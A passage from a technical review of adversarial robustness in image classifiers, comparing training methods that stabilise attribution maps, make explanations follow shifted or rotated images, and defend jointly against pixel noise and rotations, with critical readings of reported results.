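On Restricted ImageNet, AAT raised top-k intersection from 8% to 91% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but PGD still fooled the network almost every time. Under PGD, AAT networks had about 0% accuracy on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while ordinary networks had 12.1% and 11.0% respectively. AAT gave some protection only on GTSRB.

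The choice of penalty probably explains this. Like the rank measures, correlation ignores the size of the scores, so noise can shrink a whole map, and the class score with it, without a penalty. The search for δ also stops once the label changes, so training hardly penalises noise beyond that point.

The maps may be less stable than they appear in the table. Ivankay and colleagues attacked them for only seven steps, with the same settings as in training, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps. A stronger attack could lower the top-k figures, but the failure under PGD would remain.

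Adding noisy images to the classification loss restored much of the protection, though AdvAAT still had lower accuracy under PGD than adversarial training on all five datasets. When Ivankay and colleagues increased λ, the weight of the map penalty, on Fashion-MNIST, AdvAAT's maps became more stable but its accuracy under PGD fell.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also stabilised gradient maps without adversarial examples, by raising the learning rate. Their main comparison includes clean accuracy but not accuracy under attack, so it can't show whether the predictions became more robust too.

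### Penalties on integrated gradients

Chen and colleagues' 2019 method penalises the ℓ1 norm of the IG attributions for the change in loss, which limits how far noise can raise the loss. The IG-NORM version computes the classification loss on clean images and uses noisy images only in the penalty. The IG-SUM-NORM version also computes the classification loss on noisy images, which makes it adversarial training with an added attribution penalty.

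Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, replaced this penalty with two others. One concerns how a map spreads its scores over the image. A softmax turns each IG map into shares that add up to 1, and the penalty is

KL(U ‖ N) − KL(U ‖ T)

where U gives every pixel an equal share, T is the map for the true class and N is the map for its closest rival. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of shares is from another. Minimising the penalty concentrates the true class's map on a few pixels and spreads the rival's map evenly.

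The other penalty depends on the direction of the change. If noise lowers a pixel's score from 0.4 to 0.3, weakening the original attribution, the penalty is the full change of 0.1. If noise raises it from 0.4 to 0.5, the penalty is the change times the original score, or 0.04. The same increase at a pixel that started at 0.05 gives a penalty of only 0.005. Training therefore penalizes changes less when they reinforce the original map, especially at unimportant pixels.

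Sarkar and colleagues add noise to each training image, chosen to maximise its classification loss plus the change in its attributions, and then compute the classification loss on the noisy image. They are therefore training on adversarial examples, so high accuracy under PGD doesn't show that the penalties on attribution maps protect predictions.

The next table compares these methods on Flower with a small ResNet.

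| Training | Images in the classification loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Top-k intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| IG-NORM | clean | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% |
| Adversarial | noisy | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | noisy | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | noisy | 83.1% | 51.5% | 69.5% |

IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM made the maps about equally stable, but IG-SUM-NORM had nearly twice the accuracy under PGD. The difference was much smaller on GTSRB, where accuracy under PGD was 75.2% for IG-NORM and 77.1% for IG-SUM-NORM, compared with 21.1% for ordinary training and 83.2% for adversarial training. An ℓ1 penalty can therefore protect predictions even when the classification loss uses only clean images, as the completeness bound suggests.

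Sarkar and colleagues' method was more accurate than adversarial training on Flower, but this is weak evidence that its penalties help predictions. The test set has only 136 images, and the method classified 13 more of them correctly. Removing either penalty changed the number of correct predictions by only two or three. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB, the method's accuracy under PGD was 1 to 3 points lower than that of adversarial training, while its top-k intersection was 8 to 35 points higher.

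Small differences in map stability are also hard to interpret because a network's starting weights can greatly affect it. Ivankay and colleagues adversarially trained MNIST networks from seven kinds of random starting weights. Accuracy under PGD ranged only from 88.9% to 94.0%, but the top-k intersection of simple gradient maps ranged from 11% to 40%.

### Aligning the gradient with the image

Singh and colleagues approach map stability indirectly. Their bound says that a gradient which stays close to the image can't change much when the image barely changes. Their training method therefore encourages the gradient of the true class's logit to resemble the image, using

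L_attr = log( 1 + exp( d_true − d_rival ) )

Each d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient of a logit. The logit is the true class's for d_true and the highest-scoring wrong class's for d_rival. The loss is a triplet loss, which pulls one item towards a reference and pushes another away from it. If the cosines are 0.3 for the true class and 0.1 for the rival, the loss is 0.60. It would be 0.69 if the cosines were equal and 0.13 in the best possible case.

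For each training image, Singh and colleagues search for the noise that maximises L_attr, then minimise both L_attr and the classification loss on that noisy image. They choose the noise to disrupt the alignment rather than to change the predicted label. The table compares the result with adversarial training.

| Dataset | Top-k intersection: adversarial → alignment | Clean accuracy: adversarial → alignment | Accuracy under PGD: adversarial → alignment |
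|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.0% → 92.9% | 87.3% → 89.8% | 44.1% → 37.6% |
| SVHN | 39.7% → 61.4% | 92.8% → 95.5% | 50.1% → 43.6% |
| GTSRB | 86.1% → 92.0% | 98.4% → 98.5% | 87.5% → 84.7% |
| Flower | 80.8% → 79.8% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 69.9% → 33.1% |

Alignment training had slightly higher clean accuracy on all four datasets and more stable maps on three, but lower accuracy under PGD on all four. On Flower, its accuracy under PGD was less than half as high, and its top-k intersection was no better. Alignment training clearly gave some protection, since ordinary networks had 0% accuracy under PGD on three of these datasets. Researchers could train on the same noisy images without L_attr to find out how much of that protection came from the alignment itself.

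Singh and colleagues also list IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM for comparison, but those figures come from a smaller network. Even with ordinary training, the larger network, a wide ResNet, had a top-k intersection of 38.2% on Flower, compared with 8.1% for the small one. With the wide ResNet, Sarkar and colleagues' method reached 95.5% top-k intersection and 74.3% accuracy under PGD, with 90.3% clean accuracy. Noise chosen to raise the classification loss may therefore protect predictions better than noise chosen to spoil alignment, though the two methods differ in other ways.

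Ivankay and colleagues found that the benefit of alignment training depends heavily on the dataset. On Restricted ImageNet, alignment training gave 67.7% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 68.2% from adversarial training, and a top-k intersection of 92%, compared with 81% for adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave 30.5% accuracy under PGD, less than half the 69.9% from adversarial training. On MNIST, it gave 2.6%, less than ordinary training did.

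They blame the black backgrounds of the two MNIST datasets. Black pixels don't count towards alignment, so the method has no direct target for the gradient there. They add that white pixels should receive large gradients, but saturation tends to make those gradients small.

Rescaling the images so that black is −1 gives the background a target by encouraging negative gradients there, but this target is arbitrary. Setting black to 0.2 would instead encourage positive gradients, although the picture would look the same. Ivankay and colleagues tried the range from −1 to 1 and found almost no improvement in map stability. Accuracy under PGD rose to 12.3% on MNIST but fell to 20.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The missing background target is therefore at most part of the problem.

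### Changing the maps without changing accuracy under attack

Another way to test the connection is to keep adversarial training fixed and vary only the map penalty. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* by adding a term for the squared distance between an image's map and the map of a copy with random noise. A positive weight on this term penalises change in the map, and a negative weight rewards it.

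They then attacked the maps, trying to make the map of one image resemble that of another. An explanation counts as more robust if the distance between the two maps remains larger after the attack. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with distances in units of 10⁻⁷. The last column is the distance after the attack divided by the distance before it.

| Added term | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share remaining |
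|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% |
| Penalty for change | 64.9% | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Reward for change | 64.6% | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% |

Accuracy under PGD stayed almost the same while the final distance varied by a factor of six. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that explanation robustness and prediction robustness are not inherently linked. They also report that, surprisingly, penalising change in the maps makes explanations less robust.

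That second result probably comes from the measure. The maps weren't rescaled, so a penalty that makes all scores smaller also brings any two maps closer together, both before and after the attack. The share of the distance that remains after the attack differs much less between the three networks. With a ResNet18, the order reverses, and the attack left 67% of the distance after training with the penalty and 52% after training with the reward.

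The experiment therefore shows that the size of the maps can change without affecting accuracy under PGD, but it gives little evidence about their stability. Some of the other results are also suspect. On Fashion-MNIST, one adversarially trained network had 62.9% accuracy on clean images and 74.0% under attack, but a working attack should not raise accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues give better evidence that map stability and accuracy under PGD can be separated. Their smoothing block made maps more stable under random noise and changed accuracy under PGD by little more than a percentage point.

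### Stable maps and object-aligned maps

Stable maps can still be poor explanations. Gali and colleagues describe a conflict between stability training, which produces stable but almost black maps, and adversarial training, which produces less stable maps that align with the object. They attribute this conflict to near-zero gradients and curvature, which they infer from how the maps look, without reporting measurements of either.

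Their remedy uses a teacher, an adversarially trained network that already produces object-aligned maps. They keep Chen and colleagues' map penalty and add a penalty for the squared distance between the teacher's gradient maps and those of the network being trained. The new network also trains on images with noise that raises the classification loss.

The table shows their results on Fashion-MNIST. The combined score is the top-k intersection under attack multiplied by the top-k intersection between the network's original map and the reference map from an adversarially trained network.

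| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Top-k intersection | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, then map penalty and teacher | 86.2% | 76.5% | 72.3% | 55.0% |
| Chen and colleagues (2019) | 85.4% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 51.5% |
| Chen and colleagues (2019), then map penalty and teacher | 86.8% | 73.2% | 73.5% | 55.4% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 85.5% | 71.6% | 81.5% | 59.2% |
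| Sarkar and colleagues, then map penalty and teacher | 87.0% | 74.2% | 82.3% | 62.3% |

The combined score favours the remedy by design, because the teacher is also an adversarially trained network and training therefore copies the kind of map that scores well. The network in the top row is its own reference, so its two scores are equal.

Gali and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the object as the reference, separating it from the background by brightness. On Fashion-MNIST, the combined score was 42.9% for adversarial training and 40.3% for Chen and colleagues' method. Dividing these scores by the top-k intersections in the table gives a rough alignment of 93% and 56%, and the same calculation on MNIST gives 94% and 76%. This test is better evidence for the conflict because its reference doesn't come from a network.

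On Flower, however, the conflict almost disappears. Gali and colleagues used the dataset's masks, which mark the pixels belonging to the flower, to remove the background from each map. The top-k intersection between the masked and unmasked maps was 99.0% for adversarial training and 98.5% for Chen and colleagues' method. Sarkar and colleagues asked ten people which of three maps was truest to the object. On Flower, 70% chose the map from Sarkar and colleagues' own method, 30% chose the one from Chen and colleagues' method, and nobody chose the one from adversarial training. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their choices don't fit the claim that adversarial training gives the best-aligned maps.

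The remedy also raised accuracy under PGD, though this seems to depend on the teacher. When Gali and colleagues used an ordinarily trained teacher with Chen and colleagues' method, accuracy under PGD fell from 70.3% to 50.3% on Fashion-MNIST and from 88.2% to 80.8% on MNIST. With the adversarially trained teacher, it rose to 73.2% and 90.8%. Training a network to copy a teacher's maps may therefore transfer some of the teacher's robustness or fragility, while a penalty for change only discourages the network's own maps from changing.

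Combining the two attacks in one noisy image also worked better than putting them in separate copies. When each image had one copy with noise against the label and another with noise against the map, accuracy under PGD was only 55.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 71.8% on MNIST.

### Explanation-guided adversarial training

More recent methods use explanations to guide adversarial training towards relevant parts of the image. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, generate ordinary adversarial noise but keep it out of regions that a person or an algorithm has marked as important, so the network can keep using predictive features there, even fragile ones. The method aims to reduce the loss of clean accuracy and does not train the explanation maps to be stable.

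*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several goals in a method called EGAT. For each image, EGAT generates PGD noise against the label, then penalises changes in both the predicted probabilities and the explanation map. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. A guidance term pulls the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, to avoid marking the object by hand. Further terms encourage sparse maps and consistent behaviour on blends of two images from the same class.

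The EGAT experiments used a pretrained ResNet-50 and eight collections of photographs, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. Under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.02, EGAT had 98.2% accuracy on Caltech101, compared with 38.5% for ordinary training. On the other seven collections, EGAT averaged 50.5% and ordinary training 9.5%, with about the same clean accuracy.

The comparison doesn't include plain PGD adversarial training, so these gains don't show that the explanations helped. EGAT trained without its guidance term averaged 52.5% accuracy under PGD on the seven collections, slightly more than the full method. Without the adversarial part, the average fell to 17.4%, but that part penalizes both map changes and changed predictions, so this test can't separate their effects.

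In the same experiments, IG-NORM averaged 11.6% on those seven collections, only two points more than ordinary training. Its protection on small traffic signs therefore did not carry over to these larger photographs, at least with the settings Chen, Chen and colleagues used.

The evidence that the guidance term improves explanations is mixed. Chen, Chen and colleagues removed the highest-scored region of each image and measured how much the predicted probability fell, since a larger fall suggests that the network relied on that region. The term increased the fall on four of the eight image collections and reduced it on the other four. On one collection of wildlife images, the fall was 58.4 points with the term and 37.7 without it. The researchers also show a few heat maps before and after PGD noise to illustrate their stability, but don't report top-k intersection or rank correlation under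 an attack on the maps.

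## How do explanations behave when an image is shifted or rotated?

When an image moves, its attribution map should move with it. Gradient maps do this automatically if the classifier is exactly invariant to a transformation that only rearranges pixels. Trained networks are at best nearly invariant, and their gradient maps often fail to follow the image even when the prediction hardly changes.

The relationship between attributional and spatial robustness is the least studied of the three. A few experiments measure whether explanation maps move with a shifted or rotated image, and several methods train networks to produce maps that do, but these studies rarely test the same networks against pixel noise. Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between the maps of networks trained against noise, warps and rotations, but they used images that had not been moved.

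### Comparing the new map with the moved map

The right test compares the map of the moved image with a moved copy of the original map. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn this into a score:

Equiv(x) = average over T of cos( A(Tx), T A(x) )

Here A(x) is the map of image x, T is a transformation and cos is cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the map follows the image exactly.

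Top-k intersection compares fixed positions, so without this alignment it can give the opposite of the right answer. Suppose a 4 × 4 image contains a vertical stroke in column 2. The map's scores in every row are 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so the top four pixels are the stroke's. The stroke then moves one pixel to the right.

| Map of the shifted image | Scores in each row | Top-4 intersection with the original map | Top-4 intersection with the moved map |
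|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stroke | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Stays where it was | 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 100% | 0% |

Locality-sensitive measures don't solve the problem. With a margin of one pixel, both maps would score 100% against the original.

### Why an invariant classifier's gradient map moves

Let P be a transformation that only rearranges pixels, such as a circular shift, a quarter turn or a flip. Suppose that the class score satisfies F(Px) = F(x) for every image x, and that P takes pixel i to position j. Brightening pixel i before the move gives the same final image as brightening position j after it, so both must change the score by the same amount. The gradient at j in the moved image therefore equals the gradient at i in the original. The chain rule gives the same result for all pixels at once:

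Pᵀ ∇F(Px) = ∇F(x), and therefore ∇F(Px) = P ∇F(x)

The second step works because Pᵀ reverses a rearrangement.

Integrated Gradients inherits this property if the transformation leaves its baseline unchanged, as with a black image. Each point on the path to the moved image is then a moved copy of a point on the original path. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this and give a counterexample using Gradient SHAP, which has random baselines. Its map of a Fashion-MNIST T-shirt changed after a shift, although the network assigned exactly the same probability.

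A map can pass the test without explaining anything. The shift-invariant linear classifier described earlier has a uniform gradient map, which looks the same after any shift. A map that copied the image would also pass.

### What breaks the guarantee

When interpolation mixes pixels, an invariant classifier's gradient map no longer has to move with the image. For example, a half-pixel shift replaces each pixel value with the average of two neighbours. Invariance then requires only that each gradient in the original map is the average of two neighbouring gradients in the new one. If those two are 3 and −1, the original gradient is 1, so the new map can be much rougher than the old one.

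If a shift crops out the leftmost column, the shifted image contains no information about it, so a classifier that is exactly invariant to the shift must ignore that column in every image. Few useful classifiers ignore all the pixels that a permitted shift could remove. Padding also adds pixels, which can receive scores that have no counterpart in the original map.

Partial invariance is harder to notice. Suppose we add 0.001 · sin(100x), the function from the curvature example, to an invariant class score, where x is the brightness at one fixed position. This term barely changes the score, but it can add 0.1 to the gradient at that position, and this contribution stays there even when the object moves.

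Crabbé and van der Schaar found the same pattern in trained networks. They took a shift-invariant network for Fashion-MNIST and replaced its final averaging over positions with a layer that treats each position separately. After they trained it on randomly shifted images, its predictions were almost invariant, but its attribution maps followed the shifts much less closely. Interpolation can't explain this, because the shifts were circular and only rearranged pixels.

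They also tested networks with a built-in bias towards invariance under reflections and rotations in steps of 45 degrees, using CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another collection of photographs. During training, the predictions stayed almost invariant, but the gradient maps stopped transforming with the images. Interpolation may have contributed to this, because rotating an image by 45 degrees requires it.

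### Tests on photographs

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, ran a similar test on ImageNet with a ResNet50 that had 80.3% clean accuracy. They rotated images by up to 18 degrees, rescaled them by up to 11% and shifted them by up to 6% of their size. For 391 correctly classified images, they calculated the correlation between the explanation map of the transformed image and the original image's map transformed in the same way, leaving out areas that only one of the two images contained.

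The score is the average correlation over the range of transformations divided by the average probability of the correct class, after adjusting both to start at 1. A score below 1 means the explanation is less stable than the prediction. LRP is shown in its most stable version.

| Attribution method | Rotation | Scaling | Shift | Brightness change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
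| IG | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| LRP | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.01 |

Results for the same network and images varied greatly with the attribution method. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, scored highest on all three movements. But it partly reconstructs the image regardless of what the network has learned, and a reconstruction moves with the image. It also did poorly when Tětková and Hansen blacked out the pixels it scored highest and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. LRP did well on both tests.

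Training on a wider range of transformations made little difference to the scores. The comparison network, with 79.9% clean accuracy, was trained only with random crops, flips and erased patches. Crops already shift and rescale images, so the experiment is most informative about rotation. The score could also miss a real benefit, because dividing by the stability of the prediction cancels any improvement that maps and predictions share equally.

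In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) compared seven attribution methods on convolutional networks and transformers. After moving an image, they reversed the movement on its new attribution map, then compared that map with the original. They used only images whose predicted label stayed the same. Grad-CAM had the highest average consistency. Its coarse maps probably help, because two broad patches still overlap when one is slightly out of place.

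Transformers had higher COSE scores on average for all seven explanation methods, but this doesn't show that their maps follow movements better. COSE combines consistency with sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the prediction or the network changes. A consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 give almost the same COSE as a consistency of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.7. The transformers' advantage was clearest in sensitivity, and convolutional networks were slightly more consistent for Grad-CAM and its variant. The consistency score also combines results for movements with results for changes in colour and contrast.

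### Patches and windows in transformers

A standard vision transformer applies the same linear map to each image patch and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. *Eq.Bot* (2026), a paper on robot control, explains why rotation disturbs this design. A quarter turn moves each patch to a position with a different vector and turns the pixels inside it. Most other rotations mix the contents of neighbouring patches, and so does a one-pixel shift.

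*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) adapts LRP to newer transformers and proves that the resulting map moves exactly with the image if the features in every layer also move with it and the class score stays the same. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows, doesn't meet these conditions. Its windows are seven patches wide, but later layers merge patches in pairs, so moving the image by one window changes which parts of the image are merged.

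When images were shifted by whole windows, a pretrained Swin-T's HiLRP maps before and after the shift had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for gradient maps. The correlation fell as the network's internal features moved further from exact equivariance. Whole-window shifts are a favourable test because other shifts also change which patches share a window.

Averaging can make attribution maps follow the image without changing the classifier. *DAVE* (2026) averages a transformer's attributions over small spatial transformations to keep the part that moves consistently. For a complete set of rearrangements, such as the four quarter turns, one can apply each to the image, compute a map for each version, turn the maps back and average them. The averaged map follows every transformation in the set exactly. However, it hides whether the classifier relies on different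 evidence after a rotation. Crabbé and van der Schaar accordingly recommend a similar averaging method only for invariant classifiers.

Building the symmetry into the transformer would address the cause. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) constructs transformers equivariant to chosen sets of rotations and flips. Preliminary results suggest higher recognition accuracy for the same number of parameters. If the final class score is also invariant, the derivation above guarantees that gradient maps move with the image under quarter turns and flips, but not under rotations that need interpolation.

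### Sparse and dense maps

Sun and colleagues used saliency maps to explain why training against pixel noise seemed to help with local warps but not with rotations. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Caltech-256, using either ordinary training or training against PGD noise, flow-based warps, or rotations and shifts. They then computed a saliency map for each image with SmoothGrad, using 100 noisy copies of the image.

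The PGD-trained network had sparse maps that emphasised the outlines of objects. The flow-trained network also emphasised outlines, such as the edge between a horse and the background, but its maps were noisier. The rotation-trained network spread its scores smoothly over many more pixels.

To measure the difference, Sun and colleagues subtracted one network's map from another's and calculated the skewness of the differences d:

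skewness = average of ( (d − mean) / standard deviation )³

Suppose a sparse map gives one of ten pixels a score of 1 and the rest 0, while a dense map gives each pixel 0.1. Subtracting the dense map from the sparse one leaves one value of 0.9 and nine of −0.1, with a skewness of 2.7. Subtracting in the other order gives −2.7. From the median skewness over the test images, Sun and colleagues conclude that PGD and flow training made maps sparser than ordinary training did, with PGD maps the sparsest, and that rotation training made them denser.

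Skewness is an unreliable measure of sparsity, though. Two maps that each score a single pixel, one with 1 and the other with −1, are equally sparse, but the skewness of their difference is again 2.7. A network with small gradients also contributes little to the difference, so the result mostly describes the other network's map. The finding for PGD training is still credible because Lunk and colleagues found the same with a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, but the finding for rotation training has no such support.

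The evidence for the shape-based explanation is weaker. Skewness doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image, so an outline and scattered dots can have the same skewness, and the claim about outlines comes from looking at selected images. Images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another would be a better test.

Linear classifiers suggest an explanation that doesn't involve shape. Training against ℓ∞ noise favours weights on a few pixels, while invariance to shifts requires equal weights on all of them. This is consistent with a conflict between the two kinds of training. Sun and colleagues say the contrast between the maps verifies a fundamental trade-off, but that doesn't follow from comparing networks that were each trained against only one type of attack.

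### Training maps to follow the image

Several methods train the classifier so that its explanation map moves with the image. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, built a classifier that multiplies its features by a template for each class and sums the products to get the class score. The products also serve as the explanation, so the explanation always adds up to the score, a property called completeness. Training requires the templates generated from a transformed image to match the expected features of each class after the transformation is reversed. *Saliency Map Based Data Augmentation* (2022) proposes a simpler penalty, the distance between the original image's map and the transformed image's map after the transformation is reversed.

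In *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent a network from meeting such a criterion by producing the same central blob for every image. Their method, CGC, rewards the network when the Grad-CAM map of a moved image resembles the moved map of the original image more than it resembles the maps of other images. On ImageNet, CGC lowered a ResNet50's consistency loss from 3.15 to 2.64, but also lowered its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%. With 32 images per batch, the loss would be 3.47 if all the maps were equally similar and 1.65 if each matched its own image perfectly and overlapped with no other, so even after training the loss was less than halfway from the first value to the second.

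*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a consistent Grad-CAM map doesn't ensure the network uses the same evidence. Its method instead divides the image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time to a blank image, choosing those that best support the prediction, until the predicted class reaches a score of 0.7. It then trains the network to favour the corresponding regions of a transformed copy in the same order.

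On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised a vision transformer's stability score from 0.14 to 0.27, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 93.3%. The score measures how much the selected regions overlap before and after a horizontal flip, with a penalty for large regions. A version of CGC adapted to transformers scored 0.13, no better than ordinary training. Training one kind of map to move with the image may therefore not improve another kind.

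The benefit for predictions was small. Average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for a ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.3% to 80.2% for the ResNet-50 and from 83.8% to 83.5% for the ConvNeXt-B. The ConvNeXt-B also became slightly less accurate on rotated images.

These results don't show whether explanation maps that move with the image also resist pixel noise. Chen and colleagues note in their EGAT paper that DRE and AFT, two other methods that align maps across transformed copies of an image, were presented without any test or theory of adversarial robustness.

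There is a little indirect evidence in the other direction. Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer with EGAT, which trains both predictions and maps to withstand noise. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.4% to 78.8%, while its accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 36.1% to 36.7%. ObjectNet's photographs vary in background and viewpoint as well as orientation, so this is weak evidence about rotations alone. A top-k attack on Jiao and colleagues' networks and a moved-map test on EGAT's would test the connection directly.

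## Can one classifier be trained for several kinds of robustness at once?

One classifier can resist both pixel noise and rotations to a useful degree, but joint training reduces clean accuracy, robustness to each attack, or both. On CIFAR-10, a simple joint training scheme achieves accuracy under attack within about five percentage points of the limit set by separately trained classifiers. Attacks that combine a little noise with a little rotation lower that accuracy by about another ten points.

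### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several attacks in two ways, both of which run every attack on each training image. "Max" training then updates the network on the altered image with the highest loss, while "avg" training updates it on all the altered images. If noise raises an image's loss to 1.2 and rotation to 2.0, max training minimises the rotated image's loss of 2.0, and avg training minimises the mean loss of 1.6. Max training prepares the network for an attacker who picks the more harmful attack for each image. The computation needed for both methods grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

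The table gives accuracy under adversarial noise of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and under the worst small rotations and shifts found by exhaustive search. The last two columns count only the images classified correctly under both attacks.

| Dataset | Noise-trained network, under noise | Rotation-trained network, under rotations and shifts | Avg training, both attacks | Max training, both attacks |
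|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.4% | 94.6% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.0% | 82.6% | 65.2% | 65.7% |

On CIFAR-10, a jointly trained network that matched the networks trained against each attack alone could withstand both attacks on at most 71.0% of images. It would reach that limit only if it also misclassified under noise every image it misclassified under rotation. Max training fell 5.3 points short of this limit. On MNIST, it fell 7.6 points short of the corresponding limit, with 98.9% accuracy on clean images. Tramèr and Boneh interpret the MNIST shortfall as a form of the trade-off in their theorem.

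The joint CIFAR-10 network tended to fail on the same images under both attacks. Its average accuracy over the two attacks was 72.4%, which implies that it classified about 13% of images correctly under exactly one attack and 21% under neither. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly regardless of the attack. Both joint networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so they fall short only on new images. They may be memorising images because they fail to find features that are robust to both attacks.

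Avg training was also less accurate than a simple shortcut would be. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black corners, so a program could send pictures with black corners to the rotation-trained network and all others to the noise-trained one. This would give an average accuracy of 76.8% over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for avg training. The shortcut might not help against an attacker who knows about the program and chooses images to mislead it.

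### Mixing noise with movement

A classifier that resists spatial changes and noise separately may still fail on a picture that is both slightly rotated and slightly noisy. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed an affine attack, which splits one budget between spatial changes and noise according to a number β between 0 and 1. The attack tries random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels, runs PGD on each result with a budget of (1 − β)ε, and keeps the most harmful image. With β = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it can rotate the picture by up to 15 degrees and add noise of up to 2/255.

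This attack cut the accuracy of the max-trained networks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing two kinds of pixel noise, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 (which limits the sum of all pixel changes), did much less damage to a CIFAR-10 network trained on both, lowering its accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Linear classifiers illustrate why the mixtures differ. In a linear classifier, halving the noise halves its effect on the score. If one kind of noise can lower the score by 1.0 and another by 0.8, half of each lowers it by at most 0.9, so the attacker does better with the first kind alone. The effect of moving the image doesn't scale this way, because a small shift may already lower the score as much as the largest one allowed. The attacker can then combine a small shift with nearly the full amount of noise.

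Theorem 4 in the same paper proves this for the artificial data described earlier, in which a spatial attack moves the strong feature to one of N positions. It assumes a linear classifier with positive weights, the largest on the strong feature. If the most that noise can subtract from the score is counted as 1, the proof constructs an image with a score of 1.1. The most harmful move also subtracts 1, so either attack alone leaves the score at 0.1 and the label unchanged. That move uses 2/N of the spatial budget. With N = 49, the attacker can make it and still use 47/49 of the noise budget, which lowers the score by 1.96 in total, to −0.86, and changes the label.

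The theorem shows that the mixed attack causes more errors than the two separate attacks, but not how many more. The experiments measured the loss of accuracy on real images, using networks trained only on unmixed attacks. A network trained on mixed attacks might lose less accuracy.

### Raising the rotation range and the noise budget together

Kamath and colleagues train on such mixtures with a method called CuSP, which rotates each training image at random and then runs PGD on the rotated image. CuSP uses a curriculum, meaning that it starts with easier examples and moves to harder ones. Each time the learning rate drops, it widens the range of rotations and raises the noise budget. In the schedule they preferred, training starts with rotations of up to 120 degrees in either direction and a noise budget of 2/255. These rise to 150 degrees and 4/255 at epoch 75 (an epoch is one pass through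 the training data), then to 180 degrees and 8/255 at epoch 90, near the end of training.

The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, under PGD noise of 8/255 and random rotations of up to 180 degrees. The last two columns give each accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | After random rotation | PGD as a share of clean | Rotation as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
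| Noise only | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% | 56% | 41% |
| Rotations only | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% | 0% | 99% |
| Noise, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% | 57% | 41% |
| Both at full strength throughout | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% | 60% | 98% |
| CuSP | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% | 55% | 95% |
| Rotations, then CuSP | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% | 56% | 95% |

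Training a network for one kind of robustness and then the other erased the first, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A network trained on noise and then on rotations had no accuracy under PGD, the same as a network never trained on noise. When the order was reversed, accuracy on rotated images fell back to 33%.

The best results came from a warm start, with the network trained on rotations before CuSP. Compared with training on rotations and adversarial noise at full strength throughout, this raised accuracy by 12.0 points on clean images, 4.4 under PGD and 9.4 after rotation. Most of the improvement in clean and rotated accuracy seems to come from raising the noise budget gradually. Raising only the budget, with rotations at full range throughout, gave 62.2% accuracy on clean images and 61.1% after rotation, compared with 58.1% and 55.5% when only the rotation range widened and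 the budget stayed at 8/255.

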